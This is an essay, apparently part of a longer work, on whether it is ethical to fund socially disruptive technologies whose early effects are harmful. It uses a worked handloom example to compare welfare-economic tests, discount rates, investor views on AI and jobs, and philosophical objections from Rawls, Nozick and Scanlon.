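# Is it ethical to invest in technologies that disrupt society when the early effects are likely to be bad?

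## The question and the tests people bring to it

Some new technologies harm many of the people who live through their arrival and make later generations much better off. Moral philosophers and welfare economists both offer tests that bear on whether it is right to invest in such a technology, knowing that the harm will probably come first. The philosophers argue about what people may do to one another for the sake of a greater good, and the economists study whether a change leaves a society better off. Their tests can give different answers even in a very simple case.

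Suppose a machine weaves cloth more cheaply than a weaver at a handloom. As a result, 1,000 weavers each lose £10,000 a year for ten years, until they retire or find work that pays as well, while a million buyers each save £5 a year on cloth for fifty years. The weavers lose £100 million and the buyers gain £250 million. These figures are invented, though something similar happened to British handloom weavers in the nineteenth century. They also leave out the investors' profit, which would count among the gains. The weavers' £100 million is a transition loss, meaning harm that falls on people while a technology spreads, before its wider gains arrive. The buyers save only £50 million in the first ten years, and it takes them twenty years to save as much as the weavers lost.

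### Which technologies, and whose money

The sense of "disruptive" that matters most for ethics is social disruption. *Introduction* (Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues, 2023), the opening chapter of a textbook from a Dutch research programme on the subject, defines this as change that prevents important parts of human society from carrying on as before, and so produces disorder or upheaval. A socially disruptive technology does this to work, family, belief or something similarly important. The chapter's first example is the contraceptive pill, which let women put off having children. The share of women studying law and medicine rose sharply soon after unmarried women could get the pill, and people married later whether or not they used it. The chapter counts the pill as a change for the better and social media as a change for the worse, so the label describes how far a change reaches, not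 whether it is good. It also warns that a technology may affect some groups much more severely than others.

The other meaning comes from business schools. Clayton Christensen, who coined the term "disruptive technology", meant a product that does badly by the standards customers first apply but takes over the market because it does well on something they come to value. Hopster (2022), in *The Ethics of Disruptive Technologies*, argues that this is too narrow for ethics, since a technology can overturn a market without changing much else. Single-serve coffee capsules changed the coffee trade and added to plastic waste, but had no large effect on society. Hopster also points out that whether a technology is disruptive depends on the setting. Putting a thousand weavers out of work might affect only the cloth trade if they are scattered across a large country, but the effects would spread further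 if they all live in one valley where every family weaves.

Investors are all those who supply money for a technology, and their motives and powers differ. Venture capitalists buy stakes in young companies, mostly with other people's money. They need a few very large successes to cover many failures, and they usually want to sell within about ten years, so a benefit forty years away interests them only if somebody will pay for the prospect now. They often sit on the company's board and can influence what it builds. People who buy shares on a stock exchange also want a return, but they usually pay the previous owner of the shares, not the company, and a small holder's vote seldom decides anything. Foundations can spend money without expecting it back, so they can back work that has no paying customers, but then no customer can stop them by refusing to buy. Governments fund research for health,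 defence or growth, and only they can tax the people who gain from a technology and compensate the people who lose by it.

The ethicist Alex John London, in *Challenges to Evaluating Emerging Technologies and the Need for a Justice-Led Approach*, starts from the view that people are generally free to spend time and money on finding something new, and often deserve credit for it. He accepts that some people will lose their way of life as a result, as happened when refrigeration replaced the ice trade and the telephone replaced the telegraph. He wants ethics to distinguish disruptions that people must put up with from those that are unjust and call for a remedy. The economists' tests are one attempt at roughly this distinction, though they base it on total gain and loss.

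### Whether the winners could pay

A change is a Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. The loom is not a Pareto improvement, because it leaves a thousand weavers poorer, and almost no other change qualifies either. John Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, observed that any ordinary change of economic policy moves prices, which helps the people on one side of a market and hurts those on the other.

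Hicks rejected weighing the winners' satisfaction against the losers' because nobody has a common scale for what different people feel. He compared such weighing to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Anyone who combines the readings has to choose how much weight to give each one, and equal weights are also a choice.

Nicholas Kaldor had suggested a way round this a few months earlier, using the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws as his example. Repealing these British tariffs on imported grain made bread cheaper but cost landowners money. Kaldor argued that economists only had to show that the people who gained could repay the landowners in full and still come out ahead. He called whether anyone should actually repay them "a political question", a phrase quoted in Allan Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics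 and the Law. Hicks adopted the same rule, which economists now call the Kaldor–Hicks or compensation test. Under this test, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do.

The loom easily passes on the raw totals, because the buyers could hand over £100 million and still keep £150 million. It is a Pareto improvement only if the weavers actually get the money, and most of the argument is about that difference. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) found that Pareto himself argued, in an 1894 article, that compensation should count in policy only when it is actually paid.

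Hicks was uneasy about leaving losers uncompensated, but he denied that they should always be paid. He wrote that economic progress had built up "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name", and he urged economists to consider every reform together with a scheme for compensating the losers, including the cost of the scheme itself. In a footnote, however, he considered the hard-headed view that people ought to have allowed for such risks, and thought it probably decisive in the case of inventions. That would leave the weavers with nothing. This seems harsh on someone who learned a trade as a child, before the machine existed, and had no way to insure against it, whereas an investor can at least spread money over many ventures.

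Tibor Scitovsky also raised a technical objection in 1941. When a change gives a society more of one good and less of another, the winners may be able to compensate the losers, but the winners from reversing the change may be able to do the same. The test then counts both the change and its reversal as improvements. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, reply that this problem does not arise with ordinary technical progress, where a society can still make everything it could make before, and more. A better loom is progress of this kind, so the weavers' case against the test has to rest on the fact that they were never compensated.

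### When the gains arrive

The loom's losses come early and most of its gains come late, so the result depends on how much later gains count. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which later gains and losses count for less than present ones. At a rate *r*, the present value of a sum *t* years away is that sum divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*. The £5 million that buyers save in the fiftieth year is worth about £1.1 million now at 3%, and £170,000 at 7%.

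| Discount rate | Weavers' loss | Buyers' gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £100m | £250m | +£150m |
| 3% | £85m | £129m | +£43m |
| 7% | £70m | £69m | −£1m |

The loom passes the compensation test at 3% and narrowly fails it at 7%. The two sides balance at about 6.8%.

The weavers need £10 million a year from the start, but the buyers save only £5 million a year, so somebody has to borrow the rest to pay the weavers in full. Suppose a government borrows it at 3% and taxes away the buyers' whole saving. Its debt reaches about £57 million after ten years, and the tax clears it in the twenty-fifth year, after which the buyers keep their whole saving. At 7%, interest takes up nearly all the tax, and the government still owes about £36 million after fifty years.

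Governments use both rates. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, calculated a rate for the British Treasury's manual on public spending. They start with 0.5% for pure preference for the present, add 1.875% because people will probably be richer later and so value an extra pound less, and subtract 0.5% for the chance of rare economic disasters. They round the resulting 1.875% to 2% after comparing it with bond yields and other evidence. A further 1% for the risk in a typical project makes 3%. The government has since lowered its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). American guidance of 2003 used 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment. The Biden administration replaced the pair with a single 2% in 2023, and President Trump brought the pair back, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for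 Climate Policy*. The loom would therefore pass in London, while an official in Washington who ran both rates would find that it passes at 3% and fails at 7%.

Private investors are closer to the higher figure. Freeman and Groom put the safe return on British government bonds at about 2% above inflation and the extra return on shares at about 5%, for a total of about 7%. But most of that is a reward for bearing risk, and it is hard to see why the reward a shareholder expects should settle how much a cloth buyer forty years from now matters. Freeman and Groom want to keep questions of fairness between generations out of the rate. For projects that span generations, they recommend publishing the undiscounted gains and losses for each period so that people can discuss fairness separately.

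They also advise against any standard rate for the largest, "transformational" projects, partly because these may change how fast the whole economy grows. This is a problem for anyone applying the formula to a socially disruptive technology. The rate depends partly on expected growth, so a technology that raises growth changes the rate used to judge it.

### Many small gains against a few large losses

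Choosing a discount rate doesn't settle how to weigh one person's gains against another's losses. The table counts a weaver's pound and a buyer's pound as equal, which is the sort of weighting that Hicks said had no special claim. Freeman and Groom would weight pounds by income, so that a pound counts about 2.4 times as much for someone with half the income. If the weavers have half the buyers' income, their £85 million loss at 3% counts as roughly £200 million, well over the buyers' £129 million gain. The loom fails the test whenever the weavers' income is below about 72% of the buyers'. The income weights and the discount rate both assume that a pound matters less to people who have more, and Freeman and Groom recommend the same value, 1.25, for the strength of that effect in both. It is therefore difficult to justify discounting the buyers' savings because later buyers will be richer without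 also giving more weight to the weavers' losses because the weavers are poorer.

Income weights change the totals but still rely on aggregation, which means adding many small gains together and setting the total against a few large losses. Each weaver loses £100,000 over the ten years. A buyer gains at most £250, and only by buying cloth for the whole fifty years. Before discounting, it takes 400 such buyers to match one weaver's loss, and the example has a thousand buyers for each weaver. Someone who accepts aggregation will find that enough. Someone who doubts it will ask whether any number of people saving £5 a year could justify ruining one family, and a more accurate discount rate will not answer that question. The weavers' complaint is then one of distributional harm, which lies in who gains and who loses, even when the total gain is positive.

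Some people would fund the loom because they think its lasting, widespread gains justify temporary losses. Others think nobody may impose losses this large on people who haven't agreed to them, however large the total gain. A third group would fund the loom only if certain conditions were met, such as compensating the weavers or introducing it more slowly.

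## The argument for funding disruptive technology

People who would fund the loom usually defend it as part of a long run of inventions that made cloth, then steel, light and food cheap, and left the weavers' great-grandchildren far richer than the weavers had been. Their case combines several arguments, some stronger than others.

### Growth over a century

If incomes grow by 1% a year, they are 2.7 times as high after 100 years. At 2% a year they are 7.2 times as high. The descendants of a family living on £30,000 would have about £81,000 in the slower case and £217,000 in the faster one. The gap opens slowly. After 25 years the slower economy has grown by 28% and the faster one by 64%, so a voter or investor who looks only ten years ahead would barely notice it.

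In *The Case for the Longer Term*, the economist Tyler Cowen summarises the moral theory from his book *Stubborn Attachments*, which he based on how economic growth compounds. South Korea was as poor as much of sub-Saharan Africa in the early 1960s, and decades of fast growth made it rich. If the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have lived about as well as Mexicans did.

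Cowen uses growth to get round the problem of aggregation. He accepts that it is hard to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses, but he thinks life in a much richer society is clearly better for virtually everyone, as life in Denmark is better today than it was in 1930. So he favours a higher rate of sustainable growth, which leads to that richer society. His measure of wealth is broader than GDP and includes leisure and the state of the environment. He also thinks well-being should not count for less just because it comes later, though he does not object to companies discounting money. The 0.5% for pure preference for the present in Freeman and Groom's formula is the sort of discount he rejects. Even that small rate makes a person's well-being a century from now count for only about 60% as much as the same well-being today.

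The Danish comparison leaves out the people in between. A Dane who lost a trade in 1935 and never earned as much again was not compensated by the wealth of today's Denmark. Cowen's theory protects such people mainly through rights. The book's rule, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, is that inviolable human rights limit the pursuit of growth, and Cowen tells readers to think of them as "binding and absolute". These rights are therefore side constraints, meaning that a greater total good does not override them. But Cowen does little more than mention them, and he calls the idea a kind of placeholder. His rule would forbid enslaving weavers to build mills faster. It would protect them from a better loom only if losing a trade to a machine violates a right, and John Stuart Mill denied that people who lose to fair competition have any right to be spared.

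It is also hard to apply the arithmetic of compound growth to a particular investment. The loom saves buyers £5 million a year, and it still saves them £5 million in the fiftieth year, so the savings do not compound. To have the century-long effect, a technology has to raise the growth rate itself and keep it raised for decades. Steam power and electricity perhaps did that, together with many other inventions, but most products do not. Cowen thinks economists know fairly well which policies damage growth and much less about which ones raise it, and his main advice for the distant future is to invest in good institutions. *Stubborn Attachments* does not justify confidence in a particular start-up.

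Joshua Kim, an education specialist at Dartmouth who replied to Cowen's essay, accepted the arithmetic but drew the opposite conclusion. Even if growth in the United States stays below 2% a year, he expects income per person to rise from about $60,000 to nearly $90,000 by 2050. Since his grandchildren will be much richer than he is, he asks why people now should not share a bit more and accept a bit less growth. The income weights from the loom example strengthen his point. With Freeman and Groom's value of 1.25, an extra pound for someone 7.2 times as rich as a person today counts about a twelfth as much as an extra pound for the person today.

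Cowen concedes that someone who cares only about happiness has fairly modest reasons to want more wealth beyond a comfortable level. He thinks the reasons become compelling for people who also value creativity, discovery and kinder workplaces, because he expects richer societies to have more of all three. He supports redistribution that helps growth, such as feeding malnourished people, and opposes redistribution that slows it. On that view, taxing cloth buyers for 25 years to compensate the weavers would be acceptable only if the tax did little harm to growth.

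### Who keeps the gains

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovating firms keep about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations, while the rest goes to consumers and other producers. Defenders of technology often cite this figure in reply to the common suspicion that investors take the profit and leave everyone else with the damage.

Nordhaus studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He treated an innovation as something that lowers the cost of production, and compared profits with productivity growth to estimate how much of the saving becomes extra profit and how much becomes lower prices. He put the innovator's share at about 7% at first, shrinking by roughly a fifth each year as rivals copy the idea. If an invention saves £100 a year, the innovator keeps £7 in the first year, £5.60 in the second, and about £35 in all. Because the £100 saving continues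 for as long as people use the invention, the innovator ends up with 2.2% of the total.

Nordhaus was partly interested in share prices. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, describes his test of the technology boom of the late 1990s. If internet-era firms could have kept 90% of the value they created, the extra profits would have justified a rise of about $6 trillion in their market value, close to the actual rise. A 90% share was hard to believe because firms had kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations in the post-war period. A writer on Econlib (2004) could not follow how Nordhaus arrived at exactly 2.2% and doubted that the number should be treated as definitive. But the writer was not very surprised by a low figure, because corporate profits were only 10 to 15% of GDP and much of that was an ordinary return on buildings and equipment.

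Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, rounded the estimate to 2% in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and concluded that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". This goes too far, because the estimate is an average over a whole economy, and venture capitalists look for the exceptions, companies that rivals cannot easily copy. The estimate also doesn't show who bears the losses. The weavers, for example, share in the 98% only as buyers of cloth.

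Even so, if buyers gain £250 million from the loom and that is 97.8% of the total, the innovators gain less than £6 million, while the weavers lose £100 million. The investors could not compensate the weavers even with all their profit. The money would have to come from the buyers, in practice through taxes. Nordhaus's result also gives governments and foundations a reason to fund technology themselves, since a private investor who expects to keep about 2% of the value will pass over many projects worth doing.

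### The cost of waiting

Andreessen also argues in his manifesto that refusing to fund a technology can kill people. He believes AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so any slowdown in AI will cost lives. He calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, "a form of murder".

The argument for funding life-saving technology doesn't depend on calling a failure to fund it murder. That isn't what murder means, and most people think there is some moral difference between killing someone and failing to fund what would have saved them. But if a treatment would save 10,000 people a year, delaying it by a year means 10,000 people die who would have lived, and they have as strong a complaint as any displaced worker. They are also easier to overlook, because nobody knows which of the dead the treatment would have saved. A regulator or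 investor who counts only the harm done by new technology will make bad decisions.

When the manifesto appeared, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI might end. An argument that counts the lives lost through delay must also count those lost through haste, and this one gives no way to tell which number is larger.

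The argument is also much weaker for technologies that save money than for those that save lives. Suppose the weavers will all retire within ten years and nobody new enters the trade. Delaying the loom for ten years would then spare the weavers the whole £100 million and cost buyers at most £50 million. On the raw totals, introducing the loom at once leaves society £150 million better off, and delaying it leaves society at least £200 million better off. Delaying a vaccine would be much harder to justify, because people would die in the meantime. Delaying the loom would also be worse if people kept learning to weave, because the new weavers would face the same loss later.

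### Huemer on lost jobs

Much of the resistance to new technology is about jobs. The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *In Praise of Job Destruction*, argues that destroying jobs is a large part of what makes a technology good. He first describes the usual worry, in which a machine halves the labour needed to make a product, so the firm lays off workers while consumers get lower prices. People feel more for the workers than for the consumers, so they judge the machine to be bad.

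Huemer thinks this reasoning must be wrong because it would condemn nearly all past progress. In the Middle Ages over 90% of people farmed, and today fewer than 5% do. If machines simply removed work, about 85% of the population would now be unemployed. He borrows a story from the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, in which a child breaks a shopkeeper's window and onlookers say that at least the glazier gets some business. They forget that the shopkeeper would have spent the money on something else, and that society now has one window fewer. Huemer argues that anyone who sees that breaking windows makes people poorer should also see that making more with the same labour makes them richer.

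Huemer argues that the workers will find other things to do. A machine that lets one person do the work of two can lead to the same output from fewer people, or to more output from the same number. He expects mostly the second, because roughly the same number of people want to work and there is almost no limit to what people want to buy. His reasoning relies on Say's law, the principle that total supply creates total demand. People ultimately pay for goods with other goods, so a society that produces more can also buy more. Huemer accepts that later economists found exceptions, for instance when people hoard money and wages are slow to adjust, but he thinks these are small and short-lived.

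He therefore rejects the usual defence that new technology creates jobs building and repairing the machines, because a harvester that needed a lot of repair would be a worse harvester. He argues that the new jobs come from people having more to spend on everything else. If machines ever did all the work, he says, scarcity would end. Even if a few owners kept all the wealth, he argues, everyone else could go on working for one another as they do now.

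This last reply is too quick, because people who went back to growing food by hand would need land, and the owners of the machines might be able to pay more for it. Huemer also writes that the value of an hour's labour approaches infinity as machines come closer to doing everything. That can be true of tasks only people can do, but not of a task a machine does cheaply, because few customers will pay a person much more than the machine costs.

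Huemer's general argument that technology won't cause mass unemployment is stronger, and the farming example is hard to argue with. But he is answering a different complaint from the weavers'. He admits that no technology is sure to be good for everyone, and that when an improvement is confined to one industry, particular workers are more likely to lose by it, at first and "possibly even in the long term". The loom is such an improvement. He also points to the enormous rise in English wages since the Industrial Revolution, though the same record shows that many workers waited decades for it.

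### What technology investors expect

Investors in AI make versions of all these arguments, but they disagree about how much harm is coming. Some think the losses will be so small that investing needs little justification. One is David George (2026), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*. Like Huemer, he says that people who predict permanent mass unemployment assume there is a fixed amount of work to do. He points to American farming, which fell from about a third of jobs in the early twentieth century to about 2% in 2017, and to travel agencies, whose payrolls have halved since 2000. Average pay at travel agencies rose from 87% of the national average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. He also cites recent studies that mostly find no overall effect of AI on employment, with an exception for entry-level jobs in the occupations most exposed to it.

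George's travel agency figures support his argument less than he wants because they describe only the people who stayed in the business. About the same share of Americans have jobs as in 2000, and he infers from this that the others found work, but that share doesn't show what former travel agents earn now. He does concede that there will be "painful transitions" and says his firm supports retraining.

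Andreessen himself was blunter in March 2026, when he said that companies had hired far too many people and were using AI as the "silver bullet excuse" for layoffs (Angelo, 2026, *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*). In April he called stories of AI job losses "all fake" and predicted a jobs boom, Digital Today reported.

Vinod Khosla invests in AI even though he expects it to displace many workers. His firm was one of the first institutional investors in OpenAI, and he says AI will be able to do 80% of all jobs. He predicts "massive job dislocation" and says he does not know whether new kinds of jobs will appear (Munis, 2026, *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish*). He defends investing by the benefits he expects later, saying that by 2040 an income of $30,000 might buy much more than $100,000 does now, because labour will cost almost nothing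 (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts today’s 5-year-olds won’t ever need to get*). Rogelberg contrasts this with a survey of thousands of executives, 90% of whom reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. That is some evidence about the recent past, but Khosla's prediction is about the 2030s.

Khosla also thinks much of the work that will disappear is not worth saving. In Masters of Scale's *Investing in the age of AI, part 1*, a 2025 interview, he says people are right to be terrified of losing their jobs, but describes decades on an assembly line or picking lettuce in extreme heat as "servitude". He reckons that more than half the world's jobs are not ones people would choose. He has a point about picking lettuce, but people do such work because they need the wage, as he says, so losing it frees them only if the money comes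 from somewhere else. Khosla would change the tax system to share the gains, and he says that whether this happens is a choice for voters. His firm now prefers to back companies that build AI workers over those that build AI assistants for human workers. An investor who takes this position is relying on a political decision that other people have yet to make.

Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and two AI companies, takes a middle position. He thinks people wrongly blame AI for the trouble recent graduates have in finding work, according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed*. But he told Fortune (2025) that "the transition is going to be painful," as it always is with technologies as widely useful as the power loom or the car. In Fast Company Middle East he says that people have handled such transitions badly since the printing press, and that this one needs deliberate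 steering. He favors going ahead for the reason Cowen would give. He told an audience at Knowledge at Wharton that countries which embrace AI will benefit as the early industrial countries did, and that this matters for "our children and grandchildren".

All these people stand to make money from AI, which is a reason to check their forecasts but does not refute them. Their arguments also have different weaknesses. If Andreessen is wrong about jobs, his forecast gives displaced workers no reason to accept what happened to them. Khosla and Hoffman allow for job losses, but their argument depends on the moral claim that later gains can justify those losses.

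### If progress also brings the end closer

That moral claim assumes that faster progress is good for the future as a whole. Toby Ord, a philosopher known for his work on human extinction, found a gap in this assumption. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), he imagines a burst of progress that puts science, wealth, institutions, moral standards and everything else one year ahead of where they would have been. On a graph of quality of life over time, the whole curve moves one year to the left. The usual economic case for progress is that, since the curve mostly rises, life in almost every year is then better than it would have been.

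But humanity will end some day, and the result depends on whether the date of its end moves too. Suppose, for simplicity, that humanity has five years left and that quality of life rises by one unit each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| A year ahead, end a year sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 14 |

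If an asteroid or the death of the sun ends humanity on a fixed date, advancing progress by a year means that people skip one year at today's quality and gain one at the highest quality. If humanity ends because of something it does, such as inventing a weapon that soon destroys it, advancing progress also brings the end a year sooner, so people live through the same sequence of years without the first. If *q*(*t*) is the quality of life at time *t* and the end would otherwise come at time *T*, the total falls from the area under *q* between 0 and *T* to the area between 1 and *T*. The loss is the value of the first year, however steeply the curve rises, so long as life in that year is worth living. Ord compares it to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps improving, which gets the listener to the best songs sooner but means hearing one song fewer.

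Ord objects that historians can show that progress has improved lives so far without showing whether it also brings the end closer. He does not argue that progress is bad or try to say which ending is more likely. Discounting future well-being can rescue the case for progress, because people who care less about the future may accept a shorter one in exchange for good things now, but the case then amounts to impatience. Cowen can't make this argument because his theory depends on not discounting the future. He does require growth to be sustainable, which is the right sort of answer to Ord, though a Cato Institute reviewer complains that he leaves "sustainable" largely undefined.

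Advocates of progress can also reply that, in the table, the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. Advancing everything by a year gains five units if the end date is fixed and loses one if it is not. Someone unsure which is true should therefore favour the advance if the chance of a fixed date is more than one in six. In general, the chance must exceed today's quality of life divided by the quality of life in the extra final year, so the better the distant future, the less likely a fixed date needs to be. But this argument holds only if faster progress may bring a catastrophe forward without making one more likely. If a technology destroys a civilisation that would otherwise have survived, all the years that would have followed are lost.

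An undated essay, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that a civilisation that destroys itself was probably small, badly governed and short-lived, so most of the value at stake lies in futures where humanity avoids this, and faster progress helps in those futures. It acknowledges that the conclusion could reverse if self-destruction is much more likely, for example if it is 15 times as likely as the other futures and they are only 10 times as valuable.

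Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later became an AI investor, argue in their paper *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress may lower the total existential risk. Their first reason is that progress shortens the time a society spends at each dangerous stage. Suppose a stage of technology carries a 0.1% chance of extinction every year. The risk is about 9.5% if the stage lasts a century and about 4.9% if it lasts fifty years. Their second reason is that richer people will pay more for safety, so a society that grows quickly may start protecting itself sooner.

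Both reasons depend on the kind of danger. Hurrying through a dangerous stage reduces risks that build up with time, such as the risk of nuclear war while rival states keep their weapons ready to fire. Hurrying doesn't help if the risk comes from the discovery itself, because a society faces that risk once however fast it moves, and may take less care if it hurries. Extra wealth makes people safer only if they spend it on safety in time.

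Investors fund particular technologies, such as looms, vaccines or reactors, rather than progress of every kind, and nobody supposes that a better loom brings extinction closer. Ord calls speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others differential progress, and is open to it. But he points out that if advancing everything is bad while advancing some parts is good, advancing only the remaining parts is probably worse than advancing everything. He suspects that the safer parts may be moral and institutional progress, which would be awkward for people who mainly fund technology. It can also be hard to tell the parts apart in advance. The longtermist essay cites the early nuclear physicists, who could have guessed that their work might produce large explosives but learned only later that it would lead to weapons able to destroy whole cities.

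## The argument that no one may impose the losses

Most arguments for funding disruptive technology add up the gains and losses and find that the gains are larger. Critics can accept the figures and still object that some people lose while others gain, and that nobody asked the losers for their consent. Philosophers have debated for centuries whether it is right to harm some people to benefit others.

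### Builders who never live in the building

Immanuel Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), argued that human beings need many generations to develop their abilities fully, because one life is too short. Earlier generations therefore seem to work only for the sake of later ones, and only the last has the luck to live in the building that the others put up. Kant found this strange but thought it unavoidable in a species whose members die while the species goes on.

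The Russian writer Alexander Herzen was angrier about sacrificing living people for future ones. In *From the Other Shore*, his book on the failed revolutions of 1848, a character asks whether everyone alive must be a caryatid, one of the carved women who hold up the roof of a Greek temple, supporting a floor for other people to dance on some day.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) calls both men's feelings natural but misplaced. Later people cannot compensate earlier ones, and since nobody can change that, Rawls thinks it is neither just nor unjust. Institutions can be unjust, though, if they impose too much on one generation for the sake of the next. Like Cowen, Rawls sees no moral reason to count well-being for less because it comes later. He concludes that maximising total well-being may require heavy sacrifices from poor generations for the benefit of much richer ones.

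Rawls proposes a "just savings principle" instead. He imagines people choosing how much each generation should save without knowing which generation is theirs. They must choose a rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Rawls expects them to ask little of poor societies and more of rich ones. Once a society has enough to keep its institutions just, they would require no further saving.

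This principle limits what a whole generation gives up, but the weavers object to how the losses are divided within a generation. A country could save at a fair rate while a thousand weavers bore all the losses from the loom. For people alive at the same time, Rawls relies mainly on the "difference principle", which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group in the long run. He also wants the state to guarantee everyone a minimum income, so he would ask what support the weavers would have.

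Rawls's method may not protect early generations as well as he hoped. Picchio (2024) argues in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* that people choosing under Rawls's conditions would pick a principle that requires growth to continue indefinitely, which Rawls would have rejected. If this is right, the method supports Cowen's view more than Herzen's.

McCloughan (2003) thinks in *Kant's Theory of Progress* that Rawls also understates Kant's puzzle. Rawls's generations save for their successors on purpose, whereas Kant's earlier generations pursue their own ends and fight one another until the misery of war forces people to establish a lasting peace that only their descendants enjoy. The weavers are more like Kant's generations than Rawls's, since they never set out to contribute to anything.

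McCloughan also points out that people can complain of being used only if somebody is using them. Later generations cannot do anything to their ancestors, so in Kant's essay the only possible culprit is Nature. An investor, however, is a person who makes a choice. But the investor does not quite use the weavers, because the loom would make just as much cloth if every weaver found a better job the next morning. Their loss is a side effect that does not contribute to the buyers' gain.

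One reply to the weavers is that people who have gained from earlier disruptions can hardly refuse to bear a later one. Spinning machines ruined many hand-spinners in the late eighteenth century, but they gave handloom weavers cheap yarn and some years of good wages. The revised form of Rawls's just savings principle relies on a similar thought. Pontin (2019), in *The role of previous generations in the just savings principle*, explains that Rawls first imagined people saving because they cared about their descendants, and later because they would want their own predecessors to have saved.

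The philosopher Robert Nozick attacked this kind of reasoning in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined neighbours who take turns running a public address system for a day, playing music and telling stories. You never asked for it, but you sometimes open your window to listen. Nozick denied that you therefore owe them a day's work when your turn comes. That may be too strict, because most people feel some duty to return benefits they have enjoyed. But the buyers gained from earlier machines too, so if past gains create a debt, everyone owes a share of it. In the loom example, the weavers' £100 million comes to about £100 each when spread over everyone. Past gains might justify asking a weaver for £100, but they do not justify asking each weaver for £100,000 while everybody else pays nothing.

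### One large loss against many small savings

Someone may sensibly give up £100,000 over ten years to save £250,000 over the next forty, because the same person bears the loss and enjoys the gain. Rawls thought utilitarians, who judge actions by total well-being, wrongly apply this reasoning to a whole society. He wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Nozick agreed, although he disagreed with Rawls about much else in politics. He argued that a society is made up of different people, not a single being that accepts a sacrifice for its own later good, so the person who makes the sacrifice does not get the benefit. Philosophers call this idea the separateness of persons.

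Economists have made calculations about trade that resemble the loom example. Wong (2025), in *Structural unemployment and structural injustice*, quotes an estimate by Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager that trade with China gave American consumers $411,464 of purchasing power for every job it displaced. Those jobs paid about $40,000 a year, so they concluded that the gain was large enough to compensate every displaced worker. Wong objects that the people who lost their jobs are unlikely to be those who gained most. The figure is also a little misleading because nobody received $411,464, and the same economists put the average household's gain at about $1,500 a year.

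T. M. Scanlon turned the separateness of persons into a general theory of right and wrong, called contractualism, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, and Scanlon compares their objections one at a time. A principle that allows the loom costs a weaver £100,000, while one that forbids it costs each buyer at most £250. The weaver therefore has a stronger objection than any buyer, even if there are a million buyers, because their objections cannot be added together.

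In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician called Jones is trapped under electrical equipment at a television station and is receiving painful shocks. Freeing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes while millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks the station must free Jones at once, however many viewers there are, and most people agree. Someone who defends the loom by adding up its small benefits to many people has to explain why that reasoning is right for the loom but wrong in Jones's case.

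One possible answer is that cheaper goods can matter much more than football. If some buyers are so poor that their children go cold without cheaper cloth, their objections are no longer small, and Scanlon was open to counting how many people are on each side when the harms are roughly as serious. So contractualists need to know what the technology provides and to whom. They would find it much harder to object to cheap bread for hungry families than to a small saving for people who already have enough clothes.

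### Before and after the fact

Contractualists disagree about whether to compare the prospects people had beforehand (the ex ante version) or the losses that actually fall on them (the ex post version). Introducing the same machine can be permissible under one version and wrong under the other.

Suppose the loom will save each of 1,001,000 people £250 on cloth. It will also replace the work of 1,000 of them, who will lose £100,000 each, but nobody knows in advance who they will be. Each person then has a 1 in 1,001 chance of losing £100,000, which is an expected loss of about £100. Subtracting this from the £250 saving leaves an expected gain of about £150, before any discounting.

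| | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows which thousand will lose | Reject: each weaver expects to lose £100,000 | Reject: each weaver loses £100,000 |
| Nobody knows which thousand will lose | Accept: everyone expects to gain about £150 | Reject: a thousand people each lose nearly £100,000 |

An advantage of the ex ante version is that everybody in the unknown-victims case could sensibly vote for the loom. Even someone who feared a large loss enough to count it double would still expect to gain £50. Its weakness is that the verdict depends on when people's prospects are judged. Every weaver was once a baby who might have done something else, so if prospects are judged early enough, almost any machine looks like a fair gamble. But a child born to a weaving family in a weaving valley never had the same prospects as a landowner's child. The ex ante version can protect people only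 if the ignorance about who will lose is real. An investor who could find out whose work a machine will replace, but avoids doing so, should not benefit from not knowing.

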